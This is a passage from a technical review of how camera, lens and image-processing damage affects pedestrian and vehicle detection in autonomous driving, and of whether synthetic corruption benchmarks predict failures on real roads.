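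Suppose a pedestrian right in front of the car has a bounding box 400 pixels tall and 164 wide, and another person hides 40% of it. The visible part still covers 39,360 pixels, but the evaluation ignores this pedestrian because only 60% of the box is visible. It does count a distant, fully visible pedestrian whose box is 50 pixels tall and covers about 1,000 pixels.

Feifel and colleagues replaced this rule with categories based on per-pixel labels. Their method measures what share of the pixels in a box belong to the person and, if it is below 60%, checks whether other people or objects are in the way. It then divides people without substantial occlusion into a foreground group, for those at least 190 pixels tall, and a background group, for those who are shorter. The CityPersons validation images contain 348 people in the foreground and 1,269 in the background, so distant people dominate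 the usual score.

The filtered LAMR is the log-average miss rate for only one of these groups, measured at the same nine thresholds as the ordinary LAMR. A second version sets the thresholds using only "ghost" detections, which have no pedestrian nearby. Because it ignores duplicate and badly placed boxes around real people when setting the thresholds, they can be lower, and the detector can miss fewer people.

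These are the averages over 11 training runs for each backbone, in percent:

| Backbone | LAMR, reasonable subset | Filtered, foreground | Filtered, background | Foreground, ghosts only | Background, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 12.4 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 11.2 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 10.4 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

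All four backbones' foreground scores are less than half their background scores, which are close to those on the reasonable subset. MDLA-UP-34 ranks second on the reasonable subset but last in the foreground when only ghosts count. FPN-ResNet-50 moves from last to second, and its 95% interval (1.2 to 2.5) overlaps that of BGC-HRNet-w32 (1.2 to 2.0). A developer who chose by the usual LAMR could therefore pick a detector that is worse at finding the people nearest to the car.

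The foreground group still leaves out some of the most dangerous cases. A person 10 metres away who is largely hidden by a parked car falls into an occlusion category instead, as does someone mostly cut off by the image border. The method recovers near pedestrians whom the old rule wrongly treats as hidden, but readers also need the occlusion scores to see how detectors perform on the others.

On clean images, with the confidence threshold at 0.01, 37 of the 44 trained detectors found every visible person within braking distance, and the worst missed one of 348 (0.29%). These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same images to choose which version of each detector to keep. They did not measure the filtered LAMR with blur or masks, so the results don't show how much either would harm the detection of these people.

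## How cameras and image processing change the result

A corruption test usually alters a finished image file. In a vehicle, the damage occurs earlier, at the windscreen, lens or sensor, and every later processing stage changes it. Synthetic blur can therefore be easier or harder for a detector to handle than the real blur it imitates, and the same blur σ can be trivial for one camera and severe for another.

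### From the windscreen to the detector

Light from a pedestrian passes through the windscreen and lens to the sensor, a grid of cells that measure brightness but not colour. A Bayer filter covers each cell with red, green or blue, so each pixel records only one colour. The image signal processor (ISP) estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing), reduces noise, sharpens edges and adjusts brightness. The vehicle may then compress the frame to send it over its internal network, and the detector usually resizes it.

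*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists what can fail in each part of a camera. The table extends that list to the stages before and after the camera.

| Stage | Damage that arises there | What happens to it next |
|---|---|---|
| Windscreen | defocus, water, scratches | the lens can partly cancel the defocus or add to it |
| Lens | defocus, colour fringes, flare, dirt, drops | the sensor adds noise |
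| Sensor | noise, motion blur, clipped highlights, dead pixels | demosaicing spreads errors to neighbouring pixels |
| ISP | false colours, lost texture, exaggerated edges | compression removes more fine detail |
| Compression | blocky patches, lost detail | shrinking averages some of the blocks away |
| Resizing | lost detail | the detector processes the result |

Most tests add every kind of damage between compression and resizing, whichever stage it imitates.

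### Blur before noise, or noise before blur

Suppose the digit strokes on a distant speed-limit sign repeat every 5 pixels and vary by 50 brightness levels on either side of their average. The sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels. A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels leaves 4% of the strokes' contrast, or about 2.1 levels.

If the lens causes the blur, the noise arrives afterwards and stays at 5 levels. If a test blurs the recorded image, the filter averages the noise too. For noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, the share that remains is

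$$\sqrt{\sum_{u,v}K(u,v)^2}\approx\frac{1}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}$$

This is 14% at σ = 2, so the noise falls from 5 levels to 0.7.

| Order | Stroke contrast | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Lens blur, then sensor noise | 2.1 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Sensor noise, then synthetic blur | 2.1 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

Synthetic blur leaves the digits about seven times clearer relative to the noise than real blur does. This is an upper limit because demosaicing and noise reduction make the noise in neighbouring pixels more alike, so blurring the image afterwards averages out less of it. Noise reduction also slightly improves images with real blur. The difference between the two kinds of blur matters most at night, when images are noisiest.

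Synthetic blur also makes bright lights too dim. A headlamp might cover 4 pixels and be 20 times as bright as the whitest value the camera can record. If a defocused lens spreads its light over 40 pixels, each still receives twice the light needed for pure white, so the lamp becomes a large white disc that could hide a pedestrian beside the car. A synthetic blur spreads only the recorded value, which is capped at 255, over those 40 pixels, producing a faint smudge with a brightness of about 26.

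A simulation can avoid some of these errors by applying effects in the order a camera produces them. In *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) add colour fringes first, then blur, exposure, noise and a colour shift. The noise follows the pattern of the Bayer filter, and part of it depends on brightness, as in a real sensor. They trained Faster R-CNN on 2,975 computer-generated street images, with and without one altered copy of each, and tested it on real KITTI photographs. Adding the altered copies raised AP50 for cars from 54.6 to 61.9, while training on about 21,000 unaltered images gave only 58.3. Camera effects evidently account for part of the gap between rendered and real images, though this comparison doesn't test whether their order matters.

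### The same σ on different cameras

The width of a lens blur in pixels depends on the sensor's pixel size. A blur with a σ of 6 micrometres has a σ of 1 pixel on a sensor with 6-micrometre pixels and 4 pixels on one with 1.5-micrometre pixels. The same σ in pixels therefore represents a different optical fault on each sensor.

Camera resolution also changes the number of pixels on the pedestrian. If two cameras have the same field of view, but one records frames 3,840 pixels wide and the other 1,280, a person who is 255 pixels tall in the first is 85 pixels tall in the second. With the leg widths assumed earlier, a blur of σ = 3 leaves 93% of the contrast between leg and gap in the larger frame and 54% in the smaller one.

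If the detector shrinks the larger frame to 1,280 pixels, the blur shrinks to σ = 1 along with the person, and the legs still keep 93%. If the test shrinks the frame first and then blurs it with σ = 3, the legs keep only 54%. When a paper gives σ but not whether the blur came before or after resizing, readers can't rule out this threefold difference in blur width.

The effect of added blur also depends on the camera's own blur, because the squares of blur widths add. Adding blur with σ = 1 pixel increases a camera blur of 0.5 pixels to 1.12, more than double, but increases one of 1.5 pixels to 1.80, only 20% more. Measuring MTF50 after the corruption accounts for both blurs, although an ISP that sharpens edges can make the lens seem sharper than it is.

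The studies of camera failures and exposure below change images from one dataset or simulate the cameras. None of them compares recordings of the same road from two different cameras mounted side by side, with the same corruptions applied to both, although that would be the obvious experiment.

### Windscreens and lenses

The rule for adding blurs doesn't work for a windscreen and a camera lens. *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023) argues that the two form a single optical system, whose sharpness can't be calculated from separate measurements of each part. A slightly curved windscreen acts as a weak extra lens, which can partly correct a focus error in the camera or make it worse. A windscreen's factory inspection result may therefore not predict how well it will work with a particular camera.

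The same paper finds that the industry's two usual measures, refractive power and MTF, are insufficient. Refractive power does not capture several kinds of aberration, the optical errors that keep a lens from focusing a point of light to a point. Some aberrations give the blurred point a tail or stretch it in one direction, and neither Gaussian nor disc blur reproduces these shapes.

*Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2023) introduces OpticsBench, a benchmark for testing the effect of blur shapes caused by lens aberrations. It contains 40 blur kernels, covering eight basic aberrations at five severities each, and uses the ordinary defocus disc as its baseline for strength. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the blur's shape from the effect of its amount. The 2023 version tests classification of ImageNet photographs, and the three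 researchers have since extended the work to object detection.

*Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) reports that networks classifying each pixel of a road scene performed best at roughly the average aberration of their training images, not with perfect optics. This agrees with the Virtual KITTI result, where detectors trained on blurred images handled blur well. Replacing a camera with a sharper one could therefore lower performance until someone retrains the network.

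*Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) describes a case in which the training images come from a camera on the roof but the production camera sits behind the windscreen. The glass adds a kind of blur that is absent from the training images. Telephoto cameras with high-resolution sensors are more sensitive to this blur because they have more pixels per degree, so the same angular blur covers more pixels.

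In *The Differentiable Lens*, Côté, Mannan and colleagues (2022) used the detector's errors to guide lens design. They simulated lenses on BDD100K images and adjusted the glass surfaces and the detector together. Their two-element lens focused less sharply than the baseline, with an average spot size of 136 micrometres instead of 80, but its AP was higher, at 32.0 compared with 30.3. The design trades sharpness in the corners for sharpness nearer the middle, where most objects in the dataset are. This helps the average score, but the nearest pedestrians often appear towards the sides of the frame, so how well the system detects them needs a separate check.

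Focus can also drift after the car leaves the factory. Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, name ageing and temperature changes as causes. Molloy, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection*, found that lens blur disproportionately harms the detection of small objects, as their small height in pixels would suggest. They also found that some detectors tolerate blur better than others.

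### Simulated camera failures on KITTI

After listing the possible camera failures, Ceccarelli and Secci simulated them in 130 settings and ran six car detectors on the altered KITTI images. Four detectors used one camera and two used a stereo pair, in which the simulated failure affected only one camera. AP on clean images was between 86% and 90% at an IoU threshold of 0.7. The detectors are now old, so their ranking matters less than which types of image damage reduced their accuracy.

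The blur test replaced each pixel with the average of a square block. At a block width of 10 pixels, every detector's AP was at or below 60%. That blur has an MTF50 of about 0.060 cycles per pixel, nearly the same as a Gaussian with σ = 3. On Virtual KITTI frames of about the same size, that much blur lowered AP by less than one point, but those detectors had been trained on blurred images, unlike those in the block test. The two tests also differ in scoring and images, but the contrast supports the view that training explains most of the disagreement about blur.

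Colour fringes were even more damaging. Without added blur, the milder of two settings reduced the four single-camera detectors' scores to between 23% and 56%. The paper doesn't give the size of the colour shift in pixels, so it's hard to tell whether a real lens would produce fringes that strong. Scattering 500 dead pixels over the image lowered no detector's score by more than about 4 points.

Skipping demosaicing produced the most extreme result, with all four single-camera detectors falling to 0%. The simulation also doubled the image's width and height, so the change in scale contributed to the loss.

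### Pixel size, exposure and gamma in simulated cameras

Detectors can work on images that haven't been demosaiced if they are trained on such images. In *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) generated about 5,000 city scenes and simulated the path of light through a lens and onto a sensor. For each camera design, they trained a Mask R-CNN from scratch on 3,000 images and tested it on 750. Daytime car detection was almost equally good with raw sensor values and with fully processed images. Ceccarelli and Secci's networks had been trained on processed images, so their failure on raw ones is weak evidence that the cars were no longer detectable.

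The gamma setting, which controls how the camera translates light into brightness values, made no significant difference either. One version used a fixed gamma of 0.1, which made the pictures look strange to people, and another adapted gamma to each image. Liu and colleagues note that an earlier study did find an effect from image processing, but its network had first been trained on ordinary colour images. An already trained detector should therefore be more sensitive to a new gamma than these figures suggest.

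Pixel size did affect detection. The researchers kept the sensor's overall size fixed, so a sensor with smaller pixels had more of them, and measured the distance at which AP for cars fell to 50%. The values in the last column of the table come from applying the pinhole formula to their 6-millimetre lens.

| Pixel size | Distance at 50% AP | Height of a 1.5-metre car at that distance |
|---|---|---|
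| 6 µm | 55 m | 27 pixels |
| 3 µm | 98 m | 31 pixels |
| 1.5 µm | 110 to 115 m | 52 to 55 pixels |

Halving the pixel size from 6 to 3 micrometres nearly doubled the detection range, as one would expect if a car needs to be about 30 pixels high to be detected. Halving it again added only 12% to 17%. One possible cause is that smaller pixels collect less light, which makes the image noisier. Another is resizing, because the researchers' detection software shrinks wide images to 1,333 pixels by default. If they kept that setting, the images from the smallest pixels, which were about 2,560 pixels wide, lost about half their resolution before detection.

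The exposure experiment used 3-micrometre pixels. In bright scenes, the range was about 140 metres with an exposure of 0.12 milliseconds, 125 metres with 12 milliseconds and 100 metres with 0.012 milliseconds. In dark scenes, it was about 130 metres with 12 milliseconds and 35 metres or less with either of the shorter exposures. On a moving car, a long exposure also smears nearby objects, so the best exposure in the dark may be a compromise between range and smearing.

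The same 3-micrometre camera had reached only 98 metres in the pixel-size test. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, because for the exposure test the researchers dropped cars too small for a person to recognise. This removed 24% of the cars but only 0.14% of the labelled pixels.

Setting the exposure automatically from the middle of the image worked as well on average as combining three exposures, but it failed dangerously in one scene. A shiny white car in the middle of the image led to a short exposure, and the detector missed a red car in the shadow of a building. The detector found the red car when the camera combined exposures. A pedestrian in the same shadow would presumably be at risk of being missed too.

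### Shutter speed and ISO in COCO

The camera settings used for a training set's photographs could shape a detector in the same way. In *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) recovered the exposure time and ISO (the sensitivity setting, which also amplifies noise) for nearly 60% of the photographs in COCO. Almost 90% of these had a short exposure and an ISO of 800 or less.

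The researchers then sorted the test photographs by both settings and calculated mean AP for each combination with Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, YOLOv3 and RetinaNet. Scores were close to the published ones in the common combinations but varied greatly in the rare ones, in a similar pattern for all four detectors. The researchers suspect that training introduced a bias, but caution that the small number of images and differences between the objects in them may also be responsible.

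The second explanation seems strong. About 3,000 test photographs had known settings, so only roughly 300 covered the rare combinations. These were spread over about 60 cells of the grid, or about five per cell. Within each cell, all four detectors were scored on the same images, so their scores would fluctuate in similar ways even without any bias. The grid is also too coarse for driving. Its shortest exposure interval runs from 0 to an eighth of a second, which includes all the exposures of a few milliseconds that a car needs in daylight.

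A fairer test is to photograph the same objects at every setting. Tsotsos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did this with five objects, seven light levels and 64 combinations of shutter speed and amplification. Detection depended on the light and on both settings. The experiment tested detectors that were already old in 2019, but its design would suit a current test on pedestrians.

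### Compression and image quality scores

Compression combined with other image damage can sharply reduce a detector's performance. Baris, Li and colleagues (2025) tested images that were both obstructed and compressed in *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction*. When the damage affected more than 80% of the pixels, performance fell by up to 90%, even after retraining. Testing only obstruction or only compression can't show how much of this drop comes from combining them.

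Thermal images may be easier to compress. *Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception* (2024) cites a pedestrian detector for far-infrared cameras that lost almost no performance when video compression reduced the data to 0.5 megabits per second. JPEG, which compresses each frame separately, needed twice that rate. This result covers only thermal images, so it doesn't show how well detection would work with a visible-light camera on the same scenes at the same data rate.

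Researchers disagree about whether ordinary image-quality scores can predict such losses. Liu and colleagues consider them a poor guide, because networks detected cars just as well with cameras that produced unpleasant pictures. *Correlating traditional image quality metrics and DNN-based object detection*, a study of compressed camera data, argues that the scores can help. The two views are compatible if the first applies to networks retrained for each camera and the second to a detector given images with increasing amounts of one kind of damage. The question matters for IEEE P2020, an effort to standardise image quality for automotive cameras. Liu and colleagues reported that the measures under review in 2019 included MTF50 and the signal-to-noise ratio.

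### Dirt, drops and scratches on the lens

Dirt on the lens stays at the same pixels, so a roadside sign that drifts outwards in the image soon emerges from behind the dirt, but a pedestrian on a collision course may stay hidden. For example, if a car travels straight ahead at 50 km/h and a person walks towards its path at 1.4 metres per second so that the two will meet, a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels will show the person at a constant sideways distance of about 200 pixels from the centre of the image.

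A dirt spot at that position can hide the person for most of the approach. Suppose the spot is 120 pixels across and centred 30 pixels below the horizon, and the camera is 1.5 metres above the road. The spot then covers the person almost completely until the car is about 33 metres away, 2.4 seconds before the collision. The formula of Feifel and colleagues gives a stopping distance of 45 metres at this speed on a slippery road. A test on unrelated single frames would count this as a few missed people among many, although they are all the same person.

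Ceccarelli and Secci tested lens damage by laying pictures of dirt, scratches and raindrops over the KITTI images. The table gives AP for cars in percent, averaged over 36 pictures of dirt, 16 of scratches and 5 of rain, with the result for the worst picture in brackets.

| Detector | Cameras | Clean | Dirt | Scratches | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastBox | 1 | 87 | 86 (78) | 83 (68) | 71 (38) |
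| SqueezeDet | 1 | 86 | 84 (74) | 83 (69) | 67 (33) |
| SqueezeDet+ | 1 | 89 | 88 (78) | 87 (72) | 74 (41) |
| ResNet50 | 1 | 88 | 86 (78) | 82 (60) | 67 (21) |
| DSGN | 2 | 90 | 90 (88) | 89 (87) | 87 (81) |
| Disp R-CNN | 2 | 90 | 90 (89) | 89 (81) | 84 (71) |

Dirt and scratches had little effect on average, but one scratch picture lowered the ResNet50 detector's score by 28 points. The results depend heavily on which pictures the researchers chose, and without knowing how much of the view each one hid, it isn't possible to say that rain is worse than dirt in general. The stereo detectors did better, probably because their second camera was clean, but heavy rain would wet both cameras.

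Real water also changes the kind of error detectors make. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) describes how spray and water on the windscreen lower contrast and soften the edges of cars. Detectors then drew boxes that were too large or too small and produced small false detections around the rear lights. These observations come from example images rather than measured error rates.

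Lens damage affects only part of the image, so it helps to know where it is. *SoilingNet* (2019), which proposes a network to find dirt on a car's cameras, notes that perception may still work in the clean parts of the image. A test should therefore report the miss rate behind the damaged or dirty spot separately from the miss rate elsewhere.

### Occluded nuScenes and DRIVE-C

Occluded nuScenes (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025, in *Descriptor*) adds dirt, water, scratches and hazy soiling to the six camera views of nuScenes. Its scripts can also switch off one of the five radars, delete a chosen share of radar or LiDAR points, shift radar points at random, or remove LiDAR points in one direction. The dataset keeps all the original labels, so researchers can test systems that combine sensors when only one sensor fails.

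The severity levels for dirt and water are opacities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Kumar and colleagues checked them with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The index fell by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88 for dirt and by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45 for water. By this measure, the second water level is hardly stronger than the first, and the third is about as strong as the mildest dirt level.

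The dirt formula is also questionable. It adds three patterns $M_k$ to the image, scaled by the opacity α, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 255:

$$I'=\mathrm{clip}\Big(I+\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{2}M_k\Big)$$

If the dirt patterns hold positive brightness values, adding them can only lighten the image, whereas mud on a lens blocks light. Adding 60 to a coat with a brightness of 80 and a wall at 130 gives 140 and 190, so the difference between them stays at 50. The simulated dirt hides detail only where the sum reaches 255. The patches also appear at random positions, and the paper doesn't specify whether they stay in place between frames, as real dirt would.

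The team tested three existing systems on damaged data. The detection score of BEVFusion, which combines cameras and LiDAR, fell from 56.6 to 48.6, and SimpleBEV's accuracy at marking out vehicles fell from 47.4 to 34.3. The paper does not state the type or severity of the damage for these figures, or report separate results for pedestrians or signs.

*DRIVE-C* covers more kinds of image corruption but far fewer scenes. It applies 12 corruptions at five severities to ten clips, each about 4 seconds long, from two days of driving in Michigan. The corruptions include blur, noise, weather, exposure errors and an obstructed lens. The metadata lists the parameters for every altered clip. All the footage comes from one action camera behind the windscreen.

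The camera recorded compressed video at 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, and the processing shrank it to 1,280 by 720 before adding the corruptions. Synthetic lens blur therefore acts on pixels that have already been through the sensor, the ISP, compression and resizing. The clean night clips already contain some motion blur, because a typical exposure was a fortieth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 centimetres.

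The dataset has no boxes around pedestrians, vehicles or signs, so a researcher would have to add them to measure a miss rate. Without them, a researcher could only measure how consistent the detector's output is between the clean and altered clips. Either result would be rather uncertain because there are only ten clips.

### Resolution, sharpness and noise in ship imagery

The clearest attempt to vary resolution, sharpness and noise separately used satellite images. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) started with 47 scenes containing more than 24,000 labelled ships. The simulation blurred the images, reduced their resolution to 1 or 2 metres per pixel, and then added noise, following the order in a real camera. The researchers retrained three small detectors for each setting.

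Halving the resolution from 1 to 2 metres per pixel lowered AP50 in every matched comparison for YOLOv5s and YOLOX-S, by an average of 6.7 and 5.0 points respectively, and in 22 of 23 comparisons for NanoDet. Sharpness and noise had less consistent effects. At 1 metre per pixel, YOLOv5s scored 8.5 points lower with the strongest blur than with the weakest, a larger drop than the average from halving the resolution, but it scored higher at some intermediate blur levels than at sharper ones. The researchers trained each detector only once per setting, so chance may explain many of the reversals.

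Halving the resolution halves an object's size in pixels, just as doubling a pedestrian's distance does, so the result is probably somewhat relevant to roads. But ships seen from above rarely hide one another, and their distance from the camera barely varies.

Severe blur and severe noise together harmed all three detectors more than either did alone, at both resolutions. This is expected from the sign example, because noise added after the blur hides what little contrast the blur has left. A road test that blurs an already noisy image would largely miss the effect, since the blur would remove much of the noise.

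## Whether corrupted test images predict failures on the road

A corruption test is a good way to choose a detector only if detectors that do better on altered images also do better in real rain, fog or darkness. To predict failures, the test must also accurately estimate how much performance drops in those conditions. Published comparisons give moderate support for the ranking of detectors and very little for the size of the drop. Most of them concern weather, so they support tests with blur, masks or crops only indirectly.

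### Three training methods in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Michaelis and colleagues checked their own benchmark against other bad conditions. They again trained Faster R-CNN on normal street images, on the artwork-textured versions, and on both. The table below gives AP. The first four rows are for detectors trained on Cityscapes images, and the last three are for detectors trained on clear-weather or daytime images from BDD100K.

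| Test images | Normal training | Repainted only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes-C, all corruptions | 12.2 | 14.7 | 17.2 |
| Synthetic fog, thin | 30.2 | 26.2 | 32.2 |
| Synthetic fog, medium | 25.1 | 24.7 | 29.9 |
| Synthetic fog, thick | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| Real rain | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| Real snow | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| Real night | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |

Training on both kinds of image scored highest in every row, which is the best evidence here that the benchmark predicts performance on the road. But its lead over normal training shrinks from 5.0 points on Cityscapes-C to 0.4 in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night. Michaelis and colleagues give only one score per case, so gains this small could be due to chance.

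The benchmark ranks the other two methods in the wrong order. Training on repainted images alone beats normal training on Cityscapes-C but does worse in rain, in snow and at night. The rain and snow were too mild to be a proper test of this, and the "rainy" images often show only a wet road. In clear weather, the detector trained on repainted images scored 6.9 points below the normally trained one, which lost only 0.2 points in rain and 4.2 in snow. The detector trained on repainted images would therefore have stayed behind even if rain and snow had not lowered its score at all.

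Night images were a fairer test because the normal detector's score fell from 30.0 by day to 21.5, below its rival's daytime score of 24.0, so the rival would have come out ahead if its score had held steady. Instead, the rival lost 30% of its score, slightly more than the normal detector's 28%, and stayed behind. On Cityscapes-C, the rival had kept a much larger share of its clean score than the normal detector did, but none of that advantage carried over to night images.

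The ranking in thick fog matches the ranking on Cityscapes-C, but this fog is also computer-generated, so the match is between two synthetic tests. The ranking also depends on the fog's density. Normal training outperforms training on repainted images in thin and medium fog and does worse only in thick fog, so a ranking made at one severity may not hold at another.

### Synthetic and real weather across many networks

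Three training methods are too few to establish a general link. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared a larger set of networks, trained on Cityscapes to assign a class to every pixel rather than draw boxes. They scored each network on the 15 corruptions of the 2019 benchmark at severity 3 and on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

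They report Pearson correlations, which are 1 if the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, a correlation $r$ also gives the chance that two randomly chosen networks come in the same order in both tests:

$$P(\text{same order})=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The last column below applies this formula to the published correlations. A coin toss would score 50%.

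| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | all of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 | 59% |

Testing with synthetic fog is therefore not much better than chance at identifying which of two networks will perform better in real fog, and testing with synthetic frost works better. The weak result for night is unsurprising, because the benchmark's "brightness" corruption makes images lighter, not darker. Synthetic snow works well even though it doesn't look much like real snow to people.

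Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers no longer need to collect images in real bad weather, at least for comparing networks. The average across conditions supports this better than the individual conditions do. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) draws the same conclusion and counts even the weak positive correlations as support, which seems too generous. It describes the comparison in almost the same words, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

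A network that is better overall will tend to score higher in both tests, so part of the 0.759 may come from performance on clear images. The size of that part depends on two correlations that the main comparison leaves out. If clear-weather scores correlated at 0.85 with both the synthetic and the real scores, the link that remained after allowing for them would be

$$\frac{0.759-0.85^2}{1-0.85^2}\approx 0.13$$

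The 0.85 is only an assumption, but it shows that a corruption test could have a correlation of 0.759 and still add almost nothing to an ordinary test on clear images. That may not matter to someone who only wants to choose a network, but anyone who wants to know whether the corruption test was worth running needs the corrected figure.

A correlation also doesn't measure how much worse detectors perform on the road. Suppose three detectors miss 10%, 20% and 30% of pedestrians in synthetic fog and 40%, 60% and 80% in real fog. The correlation is exactly 1, but the synthetic test understates the miss rates by 30 to 50 percentage points.

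Neither comparison covers masks or crops. Blur is among the 15 corruptions, but Agnihotri and colleagues don't compare it separately with real blur.

### Several kinds of damage at once

Images taken on a rainy night combine motion blur from a long exposure, noise, water on the windscreen and glare from headlamps. Cityscapes-C and DRIVE-C add one kind of damage at a time, so researchers can tell which kind caused a drop in performance, but the datasets leave out combinations that are more harmful than their parts.

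Testing every combination of corruptions quickly becomes impractical. Twelve corruptions at five severities give 60 altered versions of each clip. Combining the corruptions in pairs gives 1,650 versions, and combining them in threes gives 27,500. Testers therefore have to choose combinations that are likely on the road, such as darkness with motion blur.

Most tests also apply one severity to the whole frame, although real fog and motion blur vary with distance. This affects how detectors rank if one gets its score mainly from near objects and another mainly from distant ones.

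Benchmarks usually give every corruption the same weight, but some conditions are more common on the road than others. Suppose detector A misses 10% of pedestrians at night and 60% in dense fog, while detector B misses 20% and 30%. With equal weights, B is better, with an average miss rate of 25% against A's 35%. But if the car meets 100 pedestrians at night for each one in dense fog, A misses about 10% overall and B about 20%. A's advantage would be even clearer if the car did not drive itself in dense fog.

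### What tracking recovers and what it prolongs

A vehicle's tracker links detections across frames by predicting where each known object should appear next and matching the prediction with a new box. It may accept an object only after several detections, so that the vehicle doesn't brake for every false alarm. If a known object disappears, the tracker usually keeps it at its predicted position for a short time.

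How much a tracker helps depends on whether the detector's misses are spread out or concentrated on the same people. For example, a camera might deliver ten frames a second to a detector that finds 60% of pedestrians in each frame, with a tracker that needs three detections within a second. The tracker accepts 98.8% of pedestrians if the misses are independent, but only 60% if the detector misses the same 40% of people in every frame. Recall in a single-frame test is 60% in both cases.

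Brief blur from a pothole is closer to the first case, and an unfocused lens or a patch of dirt is closer to the second. Even brief misses are rarely fully independent, because neighbouring frames show the same person in nearly the same pose and light.

Even a successful recovery takes time. The tracker may need a second to accept a pedestrian, and at 50 km/h the car travels almost 14 metres in that second. If the pedestrian has just stepped out from behind a van, that may be most of the distance the car has to stop in.

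Tracking can also prolong an error. If a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second disappears behind a van and stops there, a tracker that assumes constant speed will place the person 1.4 metres too far along after one second. A smear on the lens that resembles a person stays at the same pixels, so it can easily pass the three-detection rule, while random false alarms rarely do.

Memory matters even more for signs, because a speed limit still applies after the sign has left the frame. A system that stores the limit after one clear reading can miss the sign in all the other frames and still have the right limit. But if that one reading mistakes 30 for 80, the system may keep the wrong limit until the next sign. Requiring several matching readings guards against a momentary error but misses signs that are visible only briefly. It does not help when snow makes an 8 look like a 3, because the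 snow is there in every frame.

A per-frame miss rate doesn't measure these differences. A video test should also report how many pedestrians the system never accepted, how far away the others were when it accepted them, and how long each false object lasted.

### Fingerprints and mud in an end-to-end driving test

Some newer systems have no separate detector to score. An end-to-end driving network turns camera images and other inputs directly into a planned path, so a test has to score the path. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) does this with NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The benchmark's score combines several measures, including collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights, progress and comfort.

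Their addition to the driving network is a store of street-level photographs. The network retrieves 20 pictures of the next 100 metres or so of its route, taken on an earlier day, and combines them with the live images. The researchers laid five transparent overlays of real camera dirt over the live images and compared the driving scores with and without the stored ones:

| Live camera image | Baseline | With stored photographs |
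|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 (−10.9%) | 45.1 (−7.2%) |
| Handprints | 40.3 (−10.2%) | 45.4 (−6.6%) |
| Frost | 34.6 (−22.9%) | 38.1 (−21.6%) |
| Mild mud | 42.3 (−5.8%) | 47.9 (−1.4%) |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 (−53.2%) | 32.8 (−32.5%) |

Dirt on the camera clearly affects driving decisions. Fingerprints hurt the baseline's performance more than mild mud did, so how dirty a lens looks isn't a reliable guide to the harm. The stored photographs helped a lot under heavy mud but not under frost, where both systems lost about 10 points.

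The gain under heavy mud probably comes from the layout of the road and other fixed features, such as stop signs, which old photographs can show even when mud now hides them. Old photographs can't show a pedestrian who is crossing today, so the gain is not evidence of better detection of people.

The composite score can also rise while safety gets slightly worse. On clean images in the benchmark's second stage, which simulates small departures from the recorded drive, the stored photographs lowered the network's score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 91.2 to 89.5 but raised its score for progress from 68.8 to 77.1. Yeon and colleagues report only the composite for dirty cameras, so we can't tell whether the photographs also led to more collisions when the cameras were muddy.

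The test still differs greatly from driving on a road, because the overlays are synthetic and the benchmark scores planned paths in simulation. But it shows that a loss at the lens can affect the planned path, which cannot be determined from detection scores.

### RISC and the frames that a test leaves out

A test can also fail to predict road failures because it contains too few of the conditions that cause them. Hüger (2026), at the Volkswagen software company CARIAD, proposes a check for this in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*. RISC, or Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, divides the test images into overlapping "slices" such as night, small pedestrians, people near vehicles, and motion blur. Each slice gets a weight:

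$$w_i\propto\frac{\text{severity}_i\times\text{exposure}_i\times\text{overreliance}_i}{\text{detectability}_i}$$

Severity here means the harm that missing a pedestrian could cause, not the strength of a corruption. Exposure is how plausible the condition is where the car will drive, and overreliance is the risk that good average results lead people to trust the system too much. The protocol scores each image by adding up the weights of the slices it belongs to, selects the highest-scoring images for close inspection, and reports which slices contain too few images to support a conclusion.

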